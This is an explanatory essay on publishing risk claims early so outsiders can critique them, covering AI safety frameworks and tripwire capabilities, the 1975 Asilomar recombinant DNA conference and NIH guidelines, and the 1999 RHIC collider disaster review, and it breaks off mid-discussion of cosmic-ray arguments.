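# Publishing AI risks early so that outsiders can criticise and correct them

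## Why publish AI risks before they are well understood

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern systems that nobody has built yet. A researcher may suspect that a future chatbot could talk an amateur through making a biological weapon, but have no way to prove it today. Some writers on AI governance, the study of how companies and governments should control the technology, want people to publish such suspicions while the evidence is still thin, so that outsiders can find the mistakes. They are relying on open critique, which is public criticism of a published risk claim by people who did not write it. Opponents would instead delay rules until the science is firmer, stop building the systems until then, or show the warnings only to governments and a few trusted experts.

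### The evidence dilemma

In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published two pieces on the subject by Holden Karnofsky, a visiting scholar there who had earlier run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) says policymakers face a dilemma because nobody understands the key risks well. Early rules, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and get in the way of progress, but moving slowly could mean putting up with a high level of risk. He favours heavy spending on research but thinks a mature understanding "could easily take decades".

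The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes the same problem as Karnofsky and calls it the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the term in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and added that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. They make no policy recommendations, so their agreement supports Karnofsky's account of the problem but not his solution.

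Understanding AI risks well could take decades, partly because they are harder to narrow down than the risks other regulators assess. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risk from a limited set of accidents, those that damage a reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for studies of a medicine's effect on health indicators they have chosen beforehand. For AI and weapons alone, Karnofsky wants to know which parts of the work an AI system could help with, for which weapons and which kinds of attacker, how much it would help, how to tell which systems are capable of it, and what would stop a thief from stealing the system and retraining it. When he wrote, there were no past incidents to count and no dangerous systems to study. He suspects that good answers "may prove intractable until after" systems that clearly pose the risk exist.

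The case for early publication depends heavily on the suspicion that the evidence will arrive only together with the danger. If that is right, waiting for evidence means not preparing. There is much less reason to publish half-finished claims if a few years of patient research would settle most of the questions.

### Threat models and if-then commitments

A threat model is a stated chain of steps by which a technology could lead to a particular harm. The threat model for AI and chemical or biological weapons starts, roughly, from the premise that few people know how to make such weapons and hardly any of those people want to. A patient expert, advising over chat and looking at photographs of the work, might enable an amateur to make one. A capable enough AI model could fill the expert's role. Everyone with access to the model would then have an adviser, and the number of possible attackers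 would grow.

Writing the threat model down as a chain of steps lets people criticise each step. A laboratory biologist might doubt that remote advice is enough, since so much of the work depends on hands-on skill. In an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes an experiment that could test this, in which one group of novices can chat with a human expert, another group cannot, and both attempt a harmless task about as difficult as the dangerous one. If the first group did poorly, that would count against the whole threat model, even though the experiment involves no AI. Someone else might question whether an attacker could get the materials, and Karnofsky (2024) concedes in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that tight enough controls on things like DNA synthesis could keep the risk low whatever the models can do.

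An if-then commitment is a promise, based on a threat model, that if an AI model gains a given capability, given protections will be in place, even if that requires delay. The capability that triggers the commitment is called the tripwire capability. In the primer's example, it is the ability to give a malicious person advice that gives them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model can do that may release it only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get this advice from it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

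People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same promise to test for it and add protections if it appears. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the protections then too, while a sceptic expects to pay for some tests and little else. By late 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published promises of roughly this kind in a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. All three presented the documents as early versions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

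### Releasing a rough version first

Karnofsky's way out of the dilemma comes from the software business. Technology companies put out a limited product, watch what goes wrong and fix it, and he thinks people should develop risk management the same way. In outline:

1. Publish a rough version now, without waiting for the research that would justify every line of it.
2. Mark it as preliminary, so that nobody mistakes it for the kind of standard a nuclear regulator would issue.
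3. Let others find the faults, and find some yourself by trying to follow it.
4. Revise it in public, and keep going.

Karnofsky accepts the obvious complaint that publishing early produces vague, under-argued documents. But he argues that in 2024 nobody had a rigorous commitment to offer, so waiting for one mostly meant having none. AI companies were not waiting for thorough analysis before building their products, and he sees no reason why safeguards should wait for it.

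The tripwire paper, published six days before the essay, is an attempt to practise this. Company frameworks already contained tripwires, but none explained how the company had chosen them. Karnofsky proposed that a tripwire should connect to a plausible threat model, and he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The capability should be one that might arrive relatively soon, and the protections should be hard enough to need advance preparation, since an easy fix can wait until the risk looks real. The wording should also be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run in principle, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

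AI-assisted fraud illustrates the damage criterion. Early incidents might push banks to spend more on detection, which would reduce the opportunity for fraud before losses get very large. The list has six candidates.

| Area | Tripwire capability | His case for very high damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advises a college-educated non-expert as well as a human expert could, giving a substantial chance of a catastrophic release | Trillions of dollars or more, by comparison with COVID-19 |
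| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Lifts several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly well above a natural pandemic |
| Cyber operations | Brings a moderately resourced state programme level with the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate; probably a weaker case than some of the others |
| Software flaws | Dramatically speeds up the discovery of new, high-value flaws or ways to exploit them | Tens of billions of dollars a year at the upper end; also probably a weaker case |
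| Persuasion | Dramatically raises the effect of professional persuasion per dollar spent | Difficult to quantify |
| AI research | Does the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or greatly speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Speculative and much disputed, with stakes that some people put as high as extinction |

He drew up the list from conversations with company teams, the US and British AI safety institutes and subject specialists, then made rough damage estimates with collaborators and went through several drafts. None of the underlying threat models yet had an in-depth public report. He left significant objections unanswered, warned that further analysis might undermine any of the six, and wrote that he wanted to provoke discussion about where the tripwires should be. He also wanted the general public involved, because deciding which catastrophes justify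 burdensome precautions depends partly on values.

Some entries give critics more information than others. The entry on software flaws cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which did an estimated $10 billion in damage, and mentions that yearly damage from big cyber attacks seemed to be falling. Anyone can check the figure or argue from the trend. The entry on persuasion gives no damage figure. It includes a decent test of whether an AI-based campaign changes more votes per dollar than television advertising or canvassing, but a critic who accepted the result might still not know whether the harm was worth worrying about.

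Even a clearly worded tripwire may not settle how risky a model is. In explaining the third version of its framework, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that thresholds would create agreement about AI risks, but found that they had done so only to a small extent.

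Karnofsky's advice to critics is the weakest part of the argument. He wants them to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and on whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. This makes sense if the drafts are actually improving. But a company could revise its framework every six months, keep a list of open questions, and still have an error in the second step of its threat model that only critics concerned with rigour would notice.

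He had interests in the matter. Both Carnegie pieces end with a disclosure that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, the month after the pieces appeared. He works on the design of the company's safety framework, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile. The dilemma would exist whoever described it, so these interests don't refute him. But the advice to go easier on rigour deserves closer scrutiny because AI companies benefit from it.

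### Letting the public check the safety argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, wants outsiders to have much more than a draft policy. His essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed at the time that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer because they fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was trustworthy. He compares them with the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations, argued and concluded that it was safe. He expects the AGI project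 to have arguments with similar stakes, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would set off a race that the least careful developer would win. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would find out anyway. The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress. He now proposes that companies keep their model weights private but publish their best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Companies would also maintain a public safety case, a written argument for why the system is not endangering people, and invite comment on it. Employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

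He expects early publication to bring between ten and a thousand times more brainpower to the safety arguments. That range is a guess, and he says he is not confident in the overall position. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner and that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after a discussion among many more people.

The AI 2040 plan is a set of policy proposals from 2026 built around a deal between the United States and China. Under its preferred option, "total research transparency", the public could immediately see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. Weights and some data would stay inside the data centres, and a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing information would make it hard to smuggle them out.

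Much of the reasoning concerns who advises the government. If the evidence stays secret, officials have to rely on technical experts who work for the companies they are trying to regulate. Sharing it with rival companies and selected academics would help, but officials would have to choose well, and the rivals would share the industry's dislike of regulation. Publishing the evidence lets anybody write a risk analysis, so mistakes are more likely to come to light. However, it also helps secret projects elsewhere. By the plan's own very rough estimates, about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them, compared with 47% if auditors released only redacted reports and 14% if researchers had to live inside the security perimeter. The recommendation therefore depends on judging bad regulation to be a bigger danger than secret projects, and a reader who thinks the opposite should reject it.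 Another drawback is that a company that cannot hide embarrassing results may stop running the studies that produce them.

Many researchers want more disclosure but don't go nearly as far as calling for early publication of risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, asks policymakers to set up more transparency and reporting from the leading developers, but leaves open who should read the reports.

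### Waiting, or telling fewer people

One rival position is to delay AI development until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance. Karnofsky replies that a delay looks less appealing and less realistic given how long it could take to reach that point. His claim that it is less realistic is a forecast about politics. How appealing it is depends on how bad the risks are, and someone who puts a high probability on extinction may think it worth waiting a few decades. His reply therefore gives a reason to doubt that a delay will happen, but doesn't show that it would be a mistake. A delay is also compatible with open critique, since researchers could keep publishing and correcting risk claims during it, with far more time to get them right.

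Others argue that because the science is immature, AI development should continue and regulation should wait. Karnofsky answers that imperfect practice produces data, so waiting for the science to mature could delay its progress. He partly agrees, though, because a company can revise a document whenever it likes, while every change to a law takes a new political fight. He therefore suggests modest steps for governments, such as laws that push companies to publish their risk practices and accept outside audits but let companies decide the details. A person can consistently oppose early regulation and favour early publication.

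The most direct alternative to open critique is to disclose risks early but only to a restricted audience. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give governments the fullest information, including details of future training runs. Developers would receive other developers' reports on risks, incidents and safeguards only if they contributed reports themselves. Independent experts who can keep secrets would see about as much as the contributing developers. The general public is not on the list of recipients. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the reporting companies.

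One reason to limit who sees a disclosure is to encourage candour. A developer may tell a regulator about a near miss that it would never put on its website, especially if the law protects it from being sued, or if its name is removed from the copy that goes to rival developers and outside experts. Kolt and colleagues point out that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some companies from testing rigorously. A duty to publish the results would presumably discourage them more.

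An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard definition. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes these hazards as subtler than direct physical threats and easy to overlook. They include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, where a general idea does harm even without details; and attention hazards, where pointing at something already known raises the risk. Attention hazards are a problem for anyone who wants to publish early, because leaving out technical details avoids the data hazard, but a vague warning can still show an attacker where to look.

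Kolt and colleagues note that recipients under the restricted scheme may lack the capacity to protect, analyse or act on what they receive, and say governments have yet to build up the necessary skills. A small group is also less likely to include someone who knows why a claim is wrong, because that person may work in a field from which nobody was invited.

### Five conditions

Publishing a claim does not by itself improve it. The five conditions below are this reference's own analysis, based on the disagreements just described. They concern whether early disclosure can be expected to improve a risk claim, not whether the claim frightens anyone into acting.

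1. The claim is specific enough to be wrong.
2. Critics have the skill and the evidence to test it.
3. Someone must answer them.
4. Correction comes before the harm.
5. Publication adds less risk than criticism removes.

Suppose a company announces, "Our next model can hold a phone conversation in a copied voice. Within a year of its release, one fraudster will do the work of fifty, and losses at banks that identify customers by voice will double."

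This claim can be proved wrong because it specifies a method, a ratio, a kind of victim and a deadline. If losses rise by 5%, everyone will see that the company was wrong. A vaguer claim such as "AI may make fraud worse" would fit almost any outcome, so critics could only agree with it or ignore it.

Now a fraud investigator at one of the banks reads it. She knows from her case files that thieves are held back by a shortage of accounts to receive the stolen money, and rarely by a lack of time to make calls. A talking machine does not open accounts. The company's engineers would probably have missed this objection, and she can back it with records. An academic with no case files and no access to the model can only remark that fifty sounds high. Kokotajlo's multiplier counts readers, so it does not distinguish between these two readers.

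After the investigator publishes her objection, someone has to respond to it. The company may prefer not to, and if it has made expensive commitments that depend on the claim, it has a motive to steer the answer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of that company's 2026 revision, describes how the earlier policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a high threshold, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause. A regulator or an outside reviewer could respond in the company's place. If nobody does, the claim and the objection both stay online, and readers choose whichever they already favoured.

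Corrections can come too late. If the banks need six months to replace their voice checks and the company releases the model in four weeks, even an excellent correction will only help with the next model. If the warning is a false alarm, the banks may spend the money before the investigator's objection reaches them. Delay is a bigger problem than usual in AI because the models under dispute keep changing. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve its uncertainty about biological risks, and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

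Finally, publication itself can do harm. Fraudsters already know about telephones and copied voices, so they learn little from the announcement. They would learn a lot if the company attached the recordings that had fooled a particular bank's system. The company can send those recordings only to the bank, but outside critics would then lack the evidence they need to test the claim. That loss is tolerable for phone fraud, but for a dangerous pathogen, the evidence needed to check the claim may be much the same as the instructions for causing the harm.

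## Recombinant DNA research and the Asilomar warning

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry besides their main chromosome, splice in a gene from another species and return the loop to a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Biologists in the field publicly warned about the technique before they had any evidence that it could hurt anyone. The conference they held at Asilomar, California, in 1975 has become a standard comparison for later technologies. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, people have asked whether gene editing and AI each represent "another Asilomar moment".

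### From a phone call to a public warning

The first criticism was private. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the laboratory hosting it, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, when it wrote the rules for these experiments, so he knew the events well but also had a record to defend.

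In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a research conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids and put the result into bacteria. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and to publish the request. The two chairs, Singer and Söll (1973), warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed the letter that September.

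The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which became known as the Berg letter. It set out a short threat model. Researchers were using *E. coli* to copy foreign DNA. Strains of *E. coli* live in people and can pass genes to other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene from the laboratory might therefore spread widely, with effects that nobody could predict. The signers asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or link DNA from animal viruses, especially tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They also asked the NIH to oversee experiments on the hazards and to write guidelines.

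*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the 1974 letter that called for a pause in some experiments, acknowledged that its concerns rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It gave no probabilities, but it specified a bacterium, a route of spread and the kinds of gene that caused concern, so critics knew what to investigate. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many protested, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

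Scientists criticised the statement from both directions. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page reply in which he argued for tighter restrictions in places and explained when he thought *E. coli* could become dangerous. The printers had dropped a word from the version in *Nature*, so it seemed to ban research that Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, had been doing for years. Annoyed, he wrote to the journal that the statement could have been "presented less pompously".

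### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg had the final say over the invitations, and nearly everyone he chose was a leading molecular biologist. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Alexander Capron, one of a few lawyers present, recalled the meeting in an interview with Michigan Public (2025). He said that concern about dangers had prompted it, but that most of the scientists seemed more excited about the research than worried by it.

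Three working groups had drafted recommendations. When the plasmid group presented a long, strict set of rules, Anderson asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience. The virus group thought existing cancer-laboratory precautions were enough for most experiments. Its only dissenter, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers before putting animal virus DNA into them. A day later, the group amended its report to endorse both safer carriers and laboratory precautions.

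The most useful new idea was biological containment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist with Britain's Medical Research Council in Cambridge, promoted it in an afternoon session. Air locks and hoods can fail, so he wanted researchers to use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Specialists in one bacterial virus stayed up that night and designed a safer version by morning.

On the last day, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement that the organisers had spent the night writing. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing the wording.

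The published version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, ended the pause for most experiments but kept some off limits. Its central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. It also called for research on whether laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. Molecular biologists did not generally do such work, so they would need to collaborate with specialists in infection and ecology. The day after the conference, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

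### Matching containment to estimated risk

On 23 June 1976 the NIH replaced the interim rules with detailed guidelines, which according to NIH (1976) were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines combined two scales, one of which, the P scale, described the laboratory. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. P3 laboratories drew air inward through the whole room, and in P4 laboratories people worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

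The EK scale described the bacterium and whatever carried the foreign DNA into it. EK1 meant using approved plasmids or bacterial viruses in K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the combination until laboratory tests showed that no more than one in 100 million copies of a gene would survive outside special conditions. EK3 also required them to confirm this in animals.

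Each experiment received a grade on both scales, depending mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists the combinations for "shotgun" experiments, which insert a random mixture of an organism's DNA, and for virus DNA. Some of them were:

| Source of the DNA going into *E. coli* | Containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
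| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants, if harmless | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Highly dangerous germs, or genes for powerful toxins | Forbidden |

Primate DNA ranked high because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A researcher who purified a single stretch of DNA and showed that it contained no harmful genes could drop one step on either scale. Nobody had measured the risks, so the ranking depended on judgement, and Singer describes the estimates as "conjectural and speculative". The committee therefore set the levels high, planned to lower them only in response to substantial new information, and promised a review at least once a year.

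The guidelines applied to laboratories that took NIH money, and other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. An agency could enforce them on anyone who received federal funds (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but they were not law, so a private company could ignore them.

### The Cambridge hearings

In the same month the argument reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory despite objections from several of its own biologists. A local newspaper ran the story as "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings. He asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country. He also asked who lived next door and where the drains went, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had discussed what might escape from a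 laboratory. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the hearings turned a question of research policy into one of city public health, over which Cambridge had legal power.

The council imposed a moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. Scheffler says the moratorium lasted three months, but Talbot, who worked at the NIH, says six in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). According to Talbot, none of the board members had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The city made this an ordinance the next month and banned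 P4 work.

The board gave outsiders a real chance to reject the scientists' rules, and the outsiders mostly accepted them. This is some evidence that people without technical training can make use of technical claims about risk, although it comes from only one board, which had far more time and expert testimony than most members of the public get.

### Testing the hazard and relaxing the rules

The first important correction came from experts on gut infections, who agreed at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid group at Asilomar had already made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

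Researchers needed to test directly whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. Wallace Rowe, who sat on the NIH advisory committee, and Malcolm Martin, who had been at Asilomar, did so with their colleagues at the NIH and published the work in two *Science* papers in 1979. They used mice and polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, causes tumours in newborn rodents and does not appear to infect people, so the experiment ought to detect any such delivery.

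The team inserted polyoma DNA into plasmids and into a bacterial virus, grew them in K-12, and gave the products to mice. They compared the resulting infections with those from ordinary polyoma virus and its DNA. Live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect the mice, whether swallowed or injected. Some forms of the recombinant material caused infection when injected, including bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, but far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Putting the virus's DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous, though the injection results showed that some danger remained. A test with one animal virus also could not show what a toxin or hormone gene might do in the gut.

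The 1976 rules had made this test hard to run. They required experiments with animal virus DNA to use either P4 containment with an EK2 system or P3 containment with an EK3 system. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the researchers needed one of the country's few P4 laboratories to test whether P4 containment was necessary.

The NIH issued its first big relaxation on 22 December 1978, before the polyoma papers appeared. It lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. The Falmouth consensus therefore looks like the more important cause of that change, and the polyoma results seem to have supported the later relaxations. Talbot says only that risk experiments provided part of the scientific support for the changes over time.

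The NIH also had to answer its critics. It mailed the 1978 proposal to more than 2,500 people, along with its reasons for rejecting some of the suggested changes, and received 170 responses. From then on anyone could propose an amendment, which the NIH would publish for comment before the advisory committee debated it in an open meeting. The guidelines changed about every three months. The committee grew from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. The NIH replaced the committee in December 2019, and few people outside American science noticed, according to *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* (Hammond, 2020).

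### Who set the agenda, and what they left out

Science for the People, a left-wing group that included prominent geneticists, circulated an open letter at Asilomar in which it argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field on their own. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. In the organisers' defence, the questions were highly technical. The NIH also held a public hearing in February 1976 and later added lay members to its committee, though scientists had already chosen the questions by the time of the hearing.

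Historians still disagree about how much this mattered. *Taking responsibility*, an article for the fiftieth anniversary, argues that Asilomar's model of scientists governing themselves protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. Scheffler offers evidence that outside control could help the industry. Somerville, next to Cambridge, had no rules on recombinant DNA when a company called the Genetics Institute tried to open there in 1981, and the city seemed ready to ban the work. The company tried Boston, met more opposition, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Another company, Biogen, had already chosen Cambridge partly because the dispute there was over, and it helped the city restore its ordinance after officials accidentally repealed it. Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules don't fully explain their choice.

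The organisers' decision to consider only accidents is harder to defend. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". Containment levels do not prevent a laboratory from deliberately making something dangerous. One can reply that four days were barely enough for laboratory safety, and that governments were dealing with weapons elsewhere. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from running a large secret weapons programme.

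An anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 had a much broader agenda, including biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. One participant complained, in an account that GMWatch reposted, that most of the roughly 300 people there still effectively worked in biotechnology.

### The cost in research time

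Some biologists thought the warning had delayed their work by years. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, later complained to MIT that the city of Cambridge forbade work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard researchers had to borrow bench space elsewhere while they waited for their P3 laboratory. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre, because he feared delays at home.

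The voluntary pause lasted only about seven months and covered two kinds of experiment. The strict rules lasted longer, partly because the NIH answered its critics in public. The experts at Falmouth agreed in June 1977 that K-12 was harmless, but the NIH did not relax its guidelines for another eighteen months, while it held meetings, published drafts and dealt with comments.

At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation", and in 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA research. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had become law, Congress might have had to fight over it again each time the evidence improved, which is the difficulty Karnofsky raises about early AI laws.

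According to Talbot, nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard by 1983, after more than ten years and millions of recombinant clones. Bacteria were already producing human insulin, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells people who use insulin to be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar. Fredrickson thinks the conference should not be judged by the absence of disasters or by the benefits, because the participants could not have known about either. That is fair to the participants, but someone deciding whether to copy Asilomar should consider both the delay and the fact that nobody can tell a false alarm from a real one until it is tested.

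### Why critics could test this claim

This case bears most on the second of the five conditions for early disclosure to improve a risk claim, that critics have the skill and evidence to test the claim. The feared event involved a common bacterium that specialists had studied for decades, and researchers could look for the event in mice without releasing anything or endangering many people. The polyoma papers appeared less than five years after the Berg letter. A similar test would be much harder for mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules, because someone would first have to make the feared organism.

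The NIH could also act on the results. Because it paid for much of the research, it could impose rules without waiting for Congress and loosen them when the evidence changed. It had no such power over private companies, which had no grants to lose. From January 1980, the guidelines included a section inviting them to comply voluntarily.

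## Disaster calculations for particle colliders

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, does this with gold nuclei. In 1999, as Brookhaven was preparing it, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Researchers had tested fears about recombinant DNA by giving altered bacteria to mice, but no experiment could safely test whether RHIC would destroy the Earth, so physicists had to rely on calculations, which they published.

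### The 1999 scare

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from W. L. Wagner, who worried that RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that the collider might produce strangelets, which he called "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story, and the *Sunday Times* in London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Johnson (2009) notes in *The Black Hole Case* that Wilczek seems to have started the strangelet controversy while trying to calm fears about black holes.

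People worried about three kinds of disaster. A collision might squeeze matter into a black hole that would swallow the planet. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Or it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, turn negative again and attract another, until the Earth had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

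Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) quickly dismissed two of them, black holes and vacuum decay. Even on unrealistically generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. Cosmic rays (fast particles from space) have been colliding throughout the history of the universe, often at far higher energies, without setting off vacuum decay.

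Strangelets needed more care because the underlying theory is hard to calculate with. The committee listed four conditions that a disaster would require, all of which had to hold: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, collisions like RHIC's produce these lumps, and the lumps are negatively charged. Theory counted against each condition, and the committee thought this was enough to rule out a disaster, but it also wanted evidence from nature.

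### The cosmic-ray argument

The committee's first piece of evidence was the Moon. In outline:

1. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron. They hit the Moon's iron-rich surface directly, because it has no atmosphere.
2. In five billion years the Moon has had about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years.
3. If RHIC were likely to make one dangerous strangelet in that time, the Moon should already have made about 10¹⁷.
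4. A single one could have consumed the Moon, and the Moon is still there.

But collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris moves on at high speed and will probably break up when it hits something else. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, and a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive. The committee guessed how fast strangelets would emerge, and calculated that enough of those produced on the Moon would have survived to give useful limits.

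Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, made the worst-case assumption that all strangelets emerge slowly from a head-on collision. In that case, no strangelets produced on the Moon would have survived, so the Moon's existence is not evidence that colliders are safe. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Occasionally, two heavy nuclei of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, as they do at RHIC. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a star.

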